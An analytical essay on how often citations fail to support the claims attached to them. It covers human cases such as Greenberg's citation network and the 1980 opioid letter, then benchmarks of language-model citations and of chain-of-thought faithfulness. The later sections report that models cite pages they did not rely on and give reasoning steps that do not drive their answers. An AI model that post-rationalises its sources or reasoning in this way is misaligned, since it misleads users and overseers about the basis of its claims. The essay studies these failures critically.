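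Citations with a more specific purpose did not do much better in the survey. Respondents considered 69% of background citations appropriate, and 75% of those that compared the citing paper's methods or results with the respondents' own. Even a citation given for credit is usually attached to a claim, for example that Lowe devised a certain method, and a reader who opens Lowe's paper may not find that method there.

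### References copied without reading

Some authors cite works they have never opened. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, estimated how many from misprints in reference lists. They looked at 4,300 citations to a celebrated physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number occurred 78 times. An author who repeats someone else's misprint has presumably copied the reference. If the 45 authors who first made each misprint had all consulted the paper, and the other 151 had copied, the share of readers would be

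R ≈ 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

Some of the 45 may have made a fresh misprint while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, then consults the original with probability R and otherwise copies. Either way, the author has a small chance of making a new misprint. They estimated R at 0.22 from one solution and 0.17 from a more exact one, and concluded that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original. They defined reading generously, counting anyone who had consulted the paper or a trusted database when compiling the reference list.

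Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate is uncertain, partly because an author may have read the paper years earlier and copied the reference for convenience. They reply that this must be rare, because typing a reference from the original takes no more effort than copying one, but that assumes the author has the original at hand. They also put the chance of two authors independently making the same misprint at one in 10,000. A four-digit page number can have one wrong digit in only 36 ways, so some of the repeats must be coincidences. But coincidence cannot explain the misprint that appeared 78 times. If all 196 misprints had been independent slips of this kind, each possible misprint would have occurred five or six times on average.

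In a later paper, *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury added their own correction that citations with misprints are not a representative sample, because a smaller share of them come from people who read the cited paper. Copying is clearly common, but nobody has a firm figure for it, and other researchers' estimates vary widely. *Theory of citing* (2011) compares an estimate that 23% of citations are copied with another of six out of seven, and argues that the lower figure misses references copied from third sources.

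An author who copies a reference without opening the source cannot notice when it doesn't support the sentence. Wakeling and colleagues recount an extreme case. Andreas Stang published a commentary criticising a scale for rating the quality of medical studies. When he and others later examined how systematic reviews cited the commentary, they found that 98% of the indirect quotations presented it as supporting the scale.

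Errors in one paper also seem to affect later papers. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) uses 13 million pairs of sentences to measure how faithfully authors report earlier findings. When a paper reports an original claim inaccurately, later papers that cite both that paper and the original report the claim even less faithfully. This "telephone effect" suggests that authors who cite the original source may still rely on someone else's summary of it.

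### How a claim gains authority through citation

An error rate treats each citation separately, but scientists usually come to believe a claim after seeing it in many papers. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one such claim through its whole literature. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, and that this protein, known for accumulating in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, injures the fibres.

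Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every English-language paper in the PubMed database up to October 2007 that addressed whether β amyloid and its precursors are abnormally present in these fibres. He found 242 papers, with 675 citations between them on this point. He classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical of the claim, and each paper by whether it contained experimental data on the question. He then identified the ten most authoritative papers, using a method similar to those that rank web pages. All ten endorsed the claim, but only four contained experimental data on it, and all four came from the same laboratory.

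Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Paths multiply much faster than citations. If ten articles cite a review and the review cites four laboratory papers, there are 14 citations but 54 paths: the 14 single steps, plus 40 two-step paths from an article through the review to a laboratory paper. Greenberg's 675 citations formed 220,609 paths. Path counts show how far later papers could have carried a claim, but they don't measure how many people were misled.

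**Bias.** Four papers with primary data supported the claim, and six had data that refuted or weakened it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory behind the four supportive papers and reported that some of the same molecules also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so their presence may reveal little about this disease. Of 214 citations to primary data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones.

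This can happen without authors hiding anything. Greenberg points out that researchers who find negative results have little to write about afterwards, and that many later authors may never have heard of those results because no review mentioned them. To test how much the omission mattered, he simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the comparable critical papers available at the time. In that simulation, five of the six critical papers also became authorities.

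Comparing sentences with their cited passages would not expose selective citation. A checker has to search the field for papers the author did not cite.

Greenberg uses the term **diversion** for citing a paper but changing its meaning. One of the six critical papers reported no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibers" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, these three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

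A comparison with the passage should catch this. Greenberg concedes that it is debatable whether a few fibres in two patients "confirm" anything, and someone who had expected none might count them as weak support. But one of the three papers stated that the precursor protein accumulates in the fibres that contain vacuoles (small cavities), and cited patients who had such fibres without any of the protein in them. The checker needs to see the whole result, because the phrase about a few fibres looks like agreement on its own.

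The comparison would also have to be made at the right link. Only three links in those thousands of chains misreport the critical paper. An author who later cited one of the three misreporting papers accurately would pass, and so would everyone who cited that author accurately.

Between 1996 and 2007, the number of citations supporting the claim grew sevenfold, and the number of citation paths supporting it grew 777-fold. Much of this growth came from papers with no data on the question. One review article lay on 63% of all citation paths, compared with 2% for papers picked at random, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%. An author could cite two reviews and a paper on an animal model, and readers would see three sources even though all three might rest on one set of measurements.

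It is a mistake to cite a review as though it were a further experimental result. Checking each sentence against its source would miss this mistake, since the review does contain the claim. Citing a review is not wrong in itself, and a review may be the best place for a reader to start. A checker could detect the mistake by determining whether the cited document contains its own data and, if not, following its references to a document that does.

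Greenberg's last category, invention, covers claims that became facts through citation alone. One such claim was that β amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear in the muscle. He found 27 papers that presented this as hypothesis, likelihood or fact, supported by 37 citations. Nine of the 37 citations led to papers that did not mention the order of events, and others led to papers that had only proposed that order. For example, one paper stated that the deposits precede the vacuoles, but the paper it cited had said only that the deposits "may represent early changes".

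A checker can find both faults by comparing the citation with its source, but the amount of work differs. Establishing that a paper doesn't address a point requires searching all of it, because a relevant passage could be anywhere. To catch a hypothesis restated as fact, the checker has to treat "may" as part of the claim. A checker who only confirms that both sentences concern early accumulation would miss the error.

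Seven papers cited conference abstracts as if they were full articles. One gave the pages as 333–334, when the abstract had appeared on pages A333–4 of a supplement. Comparing the claim with the cited abstract would not reveal this problem, because the abstract may well contain the claim, but it lacks the methods and data that a reader would expect in a full article.

Greenberg also obtained nine research proposals on the subject that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found biased citation or invention in eight. In one, the applicants justified the study by the supposedly early accumulation, citing one paper that had stated it as a hypothesis and another that had called it likely.

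### Is Greenberg's case typical?

Greenberg studied one dispute, in his own specialty, and did most of the reading and classifying himself. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data, but deciding what a result implies still takes judgement. The most arguable decision was how to classify the paper on five patients, and the main count of bias does not depend much on it. If that paper did confirm the claim, counting it as supportive would make the 94% to 6% split more lopsided.

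Greenberg also did no experiments on whether β amyloid injures muscle. The claim could be true even though the literature on it is distorted, and scientists may have good reasons to cite some experiments more than others. He argues that quality does not explain the citation pattern, because the four favoured papers lacked counts of the affected fibres and used reagents that could not distinguish β amyloid from its precursor. A defender of those papers might weigh these faults differently.

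A single network cannot show how often this happens in science. Baethge and Jergas left out studies of citations to individual papers for a similar reason, because researchers tend to choose papers already known for being misquoted. But similar patterns occur in other fields. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* reviews several studies showing that authors in biomedicine and psychology continued to cite papers favourably after their retraction. In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) traced the idea that patients who seek opioids often have undertreated pain and are not addicted. By 2014 it had appeared in 224 articles. In 18 of these, the writers added to the idea or questioned it, using anecdotes or theory, but nobody had tested it empirically.

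The best-known case involves a five-sentence letter about opioids by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in January 1980 under the title *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of it. They concluded that, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals, addiction is rare in medical patients without a history of it. They did not mention long-term treatment or patients who take the drugs at home.

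Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 articles that cited the letter, many published after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Eleven other letters printed in the same journal at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each article portrayed the letter. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that people given opioids rarely become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that Porter and Jick's patients had been in hospital. At least 322 articles, more than half, must have done both. CBS News quotes one author who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

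Checking these citations against the source would have exposed them only if the checker read the right passage. The sentence "addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids" nearly paraphrases the letter's title, so a checker given only the title would approve it. The claim goes further than the letter's last sentence, where Porter and Jick restricted their conclusion to medical patients in hospital with no history of addiction. A citation that included those restrictions would have passed any such check, but it would still have told a doctor very little about whether to prescribe opioids for years of back pain.

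Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. This is plausible, but citation counts cannot show how many doctors the letter influenced, and doctors were also hearing from other sources that addiction was rare. In 2007, the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Some retellings of the affair also contain errors. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* says that two patients became dependent, when Porter and Jick had reported four, and its title gives the letter four sentences when it has five.

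### Recording what a citation is for

A reference number in a text does not show whether the author is offering evidence, giving credit or disagreeing. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (Shotton, 2010) proposed a vocabulary that lets authors record this in a form computers can read. The vocabulary has 23 relations between a citing and a cited work, including "obtains background from", "uses method in", "credits", "obtains support from", "disagrees with" and "refutes", and a single citation can carry several. Shotton cites Greenberg's study to show how much people could learn if citation data were openly available in this form.

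Labels like these would partly meet the objection about credit and context. A program could test for entailment where an author claims support, and apply a looser test where the author only credits the source of a method. But the labels would not show whether the author is right. The citations in the three papers that diverted the result on five patients would presumably have been labeled as support. In its basic form, the scheme also links whole documents, so a checker would still have to find the relevant passage.

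In *Micropublications*, Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014) designed a more detailed scheme, partly in response to Greenberg's findings. The smallest micropublication is a statement with a record of who made it. A full one links the statement to everything offered for or against it, including other statements, the data and the methods behind them. They contrast this with nanopublications, which encode a single statement, such as "mosquitos transmit malaria", and its origin. They argue that this is enough for a settled fact, but that in the late nineteenth century, when scientists still disagreed about how malaria spreads, nobody could have assessed the statement without the evidence.

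With links of this kind, a reader could follow a claim from one review to the next until reaching an experiment or finding that the chain ends without one. This would make amplification and dead ends easy to see. Bias would remain harder to detect because, although the scheme has a place for contrary evidence, somebody must enter it. It is also difficult to get authors to take part, because they have a strong incentive to publish a claim but little to formalise it. Earlier attempts to have authors encode their findings formally had faltered, so Clark and colleagues let them state their claims in ordinary language.

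## Citations written by language models

Language models that can search the web usually cite real pages on the right subject, but they are much less reliable at citing pages that support what they write. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models by having them run their own web searches and write reports with links to their sources. Software split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its links, and tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in it.

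For the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100% of links worked and 81 to 96% of pages were on topic. But only 38.9% (GPT-5 Mini) to 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations passed the fact check. The three open-source models scored 24 to 51% on the fact check and produced a cited report for fewer than half of the questions.

The pages GPT-5.4 cited were on topic 93.7% of the time but passed the fact check only 47.7% of the time. At least 46% of its citations therefore led to an on-topic page that, according to the judge, did not support the sentence. Topic is also a poor guide to support when comparing models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini were within four percentage points of each other on topic but 30 points apart on support.

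### How strict the fact check was

These models appear to misuse sources more often than the medical authors whom Baethge and Jergas studied, who got about 17% of their quotations wrong. But the human raters in those studies made allowances for loose citation, while several of Onweller and colleagues' rules penalize it.

Their software applies a link to its own sentence and to all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage. Suppose a model writes: "Drug X came on the market in 2019. Doctors mostly prescribe it to people over 60. In one trial it lowered blood pressure by 8 points [link]." If the linked page reports only the trial, the software counts one pass and two failures, although many readers would take the link to cover only the last sentence. Some writers do mean a link at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, so no single rule would suit every report. This rule penalises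 models that cite sparsely, and some of the differences between models may come from how they place links.

The judge also checks each pair of sentence and link separately. If a sentence makes two points and cites one page for each, both citations can fail even though the pages together support the whole sentence. A citation fails if the page contradicts the claim or doesn't contain it, or if the judge is uncertain. The failures therefore include many claims that may well be true.

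Long pages could be a further problem. The judge was given only 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, when it assessed topic. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the fact check, but if they applied one, a claim supported only further down a long page would have counted as unsupported.

The number of queries is also unclear. The paper describes 130, but the share of queries for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3%, 96.7% or 16.7%. With 130 queries, the nearest possible values would be 83.1%, 96.9% and 16.9%. Each model was probably tested on about 30. That still gives many citations, but citations in the same report share a topic and often the same mistake, so a different set of 30 queries could easily move a model's score by several points.

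Most of these rules lower the scores, so the true rates of support are probably higher than 39 to 77%. The rules probably don't explain the whole shortfall, since a model that cited every sentence separately and carefully would have lost few points. The rates may also depend on the judge.

Google's AI Overviews, the short AI-written summaries that appear with search results, have a much lower error rate. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims from March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, mostly because the pages did not contain the claim. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported this as one claim in nine. The rates aren't directly comparable, because this study counted claims, while the study with the higher rate counted pairs of sentence and link. Summarising a few pages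 for a search query is also easier than combining dozens of them into a report. But the summaries reach billions of people, most of whom presumably never open the cited pages.

### Whether more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses a tool such as web search. They found that models cited less accurately when they searched more, even though they had more sources to choose from. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed the fact check.

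| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

At every setting, over 92% of pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that the more pages a model has collected, the more easily it credits a fact from one page to another.

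Another possible explanation is that a model attempts harder claims after more tool calls. After two calls, it may write a few general sentences that almost any page on the subject would support, whereas after 150 it may write many specific ones, with dates and percentages. Its score would then fall even if it handled its sources equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how well the model supports the same claims after different numbers of tool calls.

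The individual figures also seem to rest on few citations. Opus 4.6's scores at 10, 50 and 70 tool calls exactly match 29 passes out of 39, 30 out of 49 and 29 out of 47. With 47 citations, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and more if citations in the same report tend to fail together. The score of 80.0% at two tool calls could mean only four passes out of five. The depth test results are also in tension with the main benchmark, in which the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. If those are counts per report, GPT-5.4 did better there than at any setting above two calls in the depth test.

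The direction of the effect is believable, but the fall from 79% to 17% is a poor estimate of its size. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, which examines three open-source research systems. In two of them, a component that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sampled sentences. In the third, AI-Q, a similar component summarised all the documents returned for a query at once and made mistakes in 62.0%. The systems use different models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the idea that models make mistakes mainly when they combine sources.

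### Citations lost between agents

These research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. Broadly, a searcher retrieves and condenses pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Claims can stop matching their citations at every handover. To find where this happens, Hirsch and colleagues compared each sentence an agent wrote with the material that agent had received, and sorted the errors into four types.

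1. **Hallucination.** The material does not fully support the sentence.
2. **Uncited input reliance.** The material supports the sentence, but only with the help of parts that carried no citation.
3. **Uncited output.** Cited material supports the sentence, but the agent gave no citation.
4. **Insufficient citations.** The agent gave some of the citations needed, but not all.

For example, a researcher's note might read, "Drug X lowered blood pressure in a trial [4]. Two million people take it." If the orchestrator writes, "Drug X, which two million people take, lowered blood pressure in a trial [4]," it makes an error called uncited input reliance. The figure of two million comes from the note, but a reader who follows the citation will not find it in source 4.

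In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet when Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in the final reports to their origin, 84.7% came from the orchestrator. Both results can be right because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the orchestrator had support for a sentence in its notes but failed to cite it properly. These made up roughly 58% of all errors in the final reports (69% of 84.7%).

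When a citation fails to support a claim, the claim may have come from another page that the system retrieved, in which case the remedy is to keep better track of sources. To do this, Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it the original snippets from web pages instead of the researcher's rewritten notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points, with no loss in the quality of the reports. This modest gain suggests that careless handovers are only part of the problem.

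The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the sentences. On 50 sentences that people had also labelled, it assigned the same category 76% of the time. The human annotators also disagreed with each other on some sentences (their kappa was 0.71).

### Evidence about the wrong drug

A doctor might ask about drug X and get an answer that patients taking it lived longer, citing a trial of drug Y, a related medicine. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) call it deceptive grounding when a model presents real evidence about one thing as evidence about another. They tested 13 models under conditions designed to provoke this error. In the most difficult conditions, the models made it in 8 to 87% of cases. Models with extra medical training did no better, and one made the error in 86.7% of cases.

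Those rates describe worst cases. The same authors also tested a system already in service, which is a better guide to ordinary use. They asked it questions on 740 pairs of drugs and diseases, and it made the error for 7.8% of them, or about 58 pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, perhaps because there are fewer documents about them and the search engine returns more about older, related drugs.

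Caruzzo and colleagues argue that the usual checks miss this error because every claim comes from a real document, but that depends on what the checker compares. Given "drug X prolonged survival" and a passage about drug Y, it should reject the citation. But an answer about drug X will often contain a sentence such as "In the trial, patients lived four months longer." The passage entails that sentence when it is read alone. The reader wrongly assumes that the trial tested drug X, and the checker can detect the mistake only if someone first writes out the claim in full, as Rashkin and colleagues require. A check designed for this purpose, which tested whether the evidence applied to the drug in the question, found 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of the cases it flagged were real errors.

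Keeping documents about other drugs away from the model is not enough. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence, deceptive grounding disappeared, but the models made up evidence instead. A model also needs to be able to say when its documents cannot answer a question, and better filtering does not teach it that.

### Right answers that point to the wrong place

Some citations point to a particular spot in a document, which saves the reader from searching a long report for one number. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such citations with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files averaging 40.6 pages. Models saw the pages as images and had to answer each question and draw a box around every paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer.

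To decide which evidence was necessary, Ma and colleagues hid one element at a time and asked a strong model the question again. If it could no longer answer, they counted the hidden element as crucial. A cited box matched a crucial element if

area of overlap / total area covered by the two boxes ≥ 0.5.

A model passed a question if its answer scored at least 4 out of 5 and its evidence passed either of two tests. The boxes had to match at least 60% of the crucial elements, or a judge had to give the cited evidence at least 4 out of 5 for supporting the answer. The second test gives credit for good evidence that the researchers had not anticipated.

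Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 86.1 and 85.9 out of 100 for answer quality, but Gemini passed 76.0% of the questions and Qwen only 17.5%. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models for answer quality, at 87.1, and passed 59.0%.

Ma and colleagues found that boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong element accounted for 34.8 to 51.7% of failures, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 failed 41% of the questions, so if it falls within that range, it answered correctly but cited the wrong place on about 14 to 21% of all questions. Subtracting its pass rate (59.0) from its average mark (87.1) does not give this figure, because an average mark is not a share of questions.

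Ma and colleagues also report that slightly inaccurate boxes caused only 1 to 5% of failures, and infer that the models really do cite the wrong evidence. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that is bad at coordinates may misplace a box by half a page. In one of their examples, a Qwen model answered correctly, but some of its boxes enclosed blank paper, which it is unlikely to have used as evidence.

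*RAPTOR+* (2026), a study of software that reads cancer referrals, found that Claude Opus 4.6 read the documents accurately and gave coordinates for the supporting evidence in 81.9% of the fields, but the coordinates almost always led to the wrong part of the document. Some smaller models gave no coordinates at all. According to the study, giving none is safer, because a clinician who sees no highlighted region knows that nobody has located the evidence yet.

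*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) proposes that models quote the evidence and software find the quotation on the page, so that models don't have to give coordinates. Word-for-word quotation also makes invented evidence easy to detect, but it does not guarantee that the evidence supports the claim. In one of the tasks in *PRIME* (2026), agents read the entry criteria of clinical trials and judged, for example, whether a trial was restricted to adults. The software accepted a judgement only if the agent had opened the text and supplied an exact supporting quotation of at least eight characters. Of the 298 judgements it accepted, 30 were wrong. An agent could, for instance, quote "18 years", which is long enough to pass, from "up to 18 years" and wrongly conclude that the trial was restricted to adults.

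When the software accepted a judgement only if a separate check reached the same answer, 6 of the 222 accepted judgements were wrong. This requirement reduced the number accepted by 76 but the number of errors by only 24, so it apparently also held back many correct judgements.

### Testing whether the model used the source

In *CiteVQA*, the models had probably used the documents, since Ma and colleagues had discarded questions that a large model could answer without them. But a model may also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a page that agrees. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. The system retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and Document 2 says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model may find the answer in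 Document 1 and cite it, or it may already know the answer and cite Document 1 only because it agrees. The output looks the same in both cases, but the second citation is post-rationalised, because the model did not rely on the document for its answer. If the model instead cites Document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong.

The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal influence on the claim. Two tests follow from this definition. Changing the relevant information in the document should change either the answer or how the model reaches it. Adding an irrelevant document should not change the citations, as long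 as the answer stays the same.

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 questions that real people had asked.

1. The model answered a question using five retrieved passages from Wikipedia. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
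2. The researchers took the cited words, "Carl Weathers", and pasted them onto the end of another passage. In this example it was about President Nixon's State of the Union address of 1974.
3. The model answered the question again with the doctored passage among its documents.
4. If the same words appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the doctored passage for them. They discarded the cases in which the words had changed, about a third of the total.

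In the *Rocky* example, the model cited passages 1 and 2 again, along with the one about Nixon. When the researchers doctored randomly chosen passages in the same way, the model cited them in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. They also doctored passages that the model had considered relevant but had not cited. It cited these in 273 of 476 cases, the source of the much-repeated figure of "up to 57%". For passages that it had originally cited for something else, the result was 290 of 525, or 55%.

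So pasting a few words into a passage is often enough to get it cited, which is good evidence that Command-R+ partly chose its citations by matching words. The paper's 57% figure is the share of doctored passages that the model cited in the condition that produced the most citations. It does not show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalised, although the abstract can be read that way.

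An unfaithful citation also does not show that the model answered from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the third citation is unfaithful, but the model may have correctly taken the name from retrieved passages 1 and 2, then cited a third passage because the name also appeared there.

A relevant passage with the answer pasted onto it may also be a real clue. If a passage about the cast of *Rocky* ends with "Carl Weathers", a reader could reasonably guess why the name is there. Wallat and colleagues tested this by giving the model only the doctored passage. In 57 of the 273 cases where the model had cited a relevant passage, that passage alone was enough for it to produce the original words. It did so in 111 cases when given all the passages it had first cited. Leaving out those 57 cases would lower the rate from 57% to about 45%. This correction is rough, because the model may have known some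 of those answers anyway.

The test can also miss post-rationalisation. It catches a model that cites the nightlife document, but not one that already has the answer from training and then picks Document 1 to support it. The rate of post-rationalisation in ordinary use could therefore be lower or higher than 57%. The study also covers only one model, in a compressed version, and Wallat and colleagues call for larger studies with other models.

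### False evidence and the inside of the model

Researchers could detect the more careful kind of post-rationalisation by planting a false statement, such as changing Document 1 to give Bonn as the capital. A model that relies on the document should then answer "Bonn", or at least point out the conflict. If it still answers "Berlin" and cites the altered document, a comparison of the two will show that it did not rely on the document.

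Altering a famous fact in a document is a poor test of whether a model relies on its sources. The model might reasonably reject the altered fact but still rely on documents about unfamiliar subjects. It would be better to alter a detail that stays plausible after the change. For example, researchers could change a 12% fall in deaths in an obscure trial to 17%. If the report still gives 12%, the number must have come from somewhere else. If it gives 17%, the model relied on the altered passage. We can only infer that it also relied on the original passage, which agreed with what it had already learned.

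Deleting passages avoids the need for falsehoods. Researchers can remove random subsets of the retrieved passages, measure each time how probable the model finds its original answer, and fit an equation such as

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it is not. A large weight wᵢ suggests that the answer depended on passage i. The method struggles when sources repeat each other. If three passages all name Berlin as the capital, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and a simple equation may give each a small weight although the model read the answer in one of them. The same happens if the model could have fallen back on its memory. The experiment reveals whether the model needed the passage, which is different from whether it used it.

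To find out what the model used, researchers have to examine its computation. They can measure how sensitive each word of the answer is to each part of the input, then compare the most influential passages with the ones the model cited. This can show that the answer drew on Document 2 while the citation names Document 1. It does not show what the model took from a passage, because the word "Berlin" alone might have had the effect, without the statement around it. Wallat and colleagues did not attempt the first of their two tests because they considered current methods of analysis insufficient for it. They also acknowledge that their experiment assumes a pasted phrase leaves the rest of the model's processing unchanged, which researchers could confirm only by examining that processing.

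### Does reliance matter if the passage supports the claim?

A sceptic could say this effort is unnecessary, since a sound source that supports the claim is just as useful to the reader if the model found it after settling on the claim. Mathematicians often believe a theorem long before they find a proof, and that doesn't make the proof any weaker.

The sceptic is right about single claims that have one authoritative source. If someone wants to know what a statute says and the citation leads to the statute, it doesn't matter how the model found it.

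The argument is weaker when there are many sources of uneven quality, because a model that starts from the claim can keep looking until it finds one that agrees. Suppose the model believes something false, and 5% of the pages on the subject repeat the mistake. If the model opened one page at random and reported what it found, it would cite this falsehood 5% of the time. If it goes through 30 pages in search of one that agrees, and the pages are independent, its chance of finding one is

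1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

If a model searches until it finds a page that agrees with a claim, that page will entail the claim, so the citation passes the check. Suppose 60% of pages would state the claim if it were true, and 5% if it were false. A page chosen at random is then 12 times as likely to state the claim if it is true as if it is false. A model that searches until it finds agreement is only about 1.3 times as likely to succeed if the claim is true. The reader sees the same page and the same sentence in both cases, but learns almost nothing from the second about whether the claim is true.

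Knowing whether a model relied on the source it cites also helps to predict what it will do next. Suppose two systems answer questions about well-known drugs, and all their citations pass an entailment test. One reads its sources, while the other answers from memory and then looks for a matching page. If the recommended dose of a drug changes, the first system reports the new dose. The second repeats the old one, and if an outdated leaflet is still online, it can cite that and pass the test again. Entailment tests on the earlier answers could not have told the two systems apart. Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name its memory as the source. But a page found afterwards can still help a reader check the claim, so it seems better to keep the link and say that the model found it afterwards, if models could report this reliably.

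The same problem arises with facts that a model mentions in its written reasoning, where there may be no link to follow. For cited sources, a hospital choosing between the two systems could at least test them on questions where the right answer has recently changed and the old one is still easy to find.

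## Facts in written reasoning that do not bear on the answer

Readers tend to take the facts in a model's chain of thought as the reasons for its answer. A fact has logical bearing on a conclusion if the conclusion follows from the stated facts with it but not without it. It has causal bearing if the model would have answered differently without it. Readers can judge logical bearing from the text, but finding causal bearing takes an experiment because it depends on what happened inside the model.

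*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can illustrate both. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Under the rules, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and the right answer is yes. The table lists four facts that a model might mention, with invented results for removing or changing each one.

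| | The answer depends on it | The answer does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The argument needs it** | "Charlie was born in 2005." If the year is 1995, the model answers no. | "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023." The step is valid, but the model copied "yes" from an answer key left in the prompt. |
| **The argument does not need it** | "Bob owns a large house." The rules ignore property, but the model answers no, and without this fact it answers yes. | "Charlie was named after his grandfather." |

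An entailment check can distinguish between the rows of this table but not between the columns. The step about Charlie's age would pass the check, just as a post-rationalised citation can.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, combine both questions in one calculation. For each step A, they take a smallest set S of earlier steps from which A follows, given the question. They then divide up the information that the earlier steps give the model about A:

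I(A; all earlier steps) = I(A; S) + I(A; the other earlier steps | S).

The last term measures how much the model's answer depends on steps the argument doesn't need, once the steps in S are given. If a sentence about Bob's house changes the answer, this term is above zero. On maths problems and questions that require combining several facts, models were less certain of answers that depended more on steps outside S. But this dependence was not consistently related to whether the answer was right, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model used the reasons it gave. The result can depend on the choice of S, since a step may follow from either of two earlier ones.

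### Altering a step to see whether the answer changes

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether written reasoning affects a model's answer by altering the reasoning. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Lanham and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often give the same answer when someone corrupts their reasoning or cuts it short. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that audited invented references, extended this to single steps in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, using a measure they call the True-Thinking Score.

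They treat each sentence as a step. To alter one, they change its numbers by up to 3 in either direction, or delete the sentence if it has none. They then cut the reasoning off at that point, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model assigns to its original answer. They make two comparisons.

1. They leave the earlier steps intact and compare the probability after the original step with the probability after the altered one. A large difference means that the answer needed the step.
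2. They change the numbers in all the earlier steps and compare again. A large difference means that the step can lead the model to the answer with little help from the others.

The score is the average size of the two differences:

score = (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps altered|) / 2.

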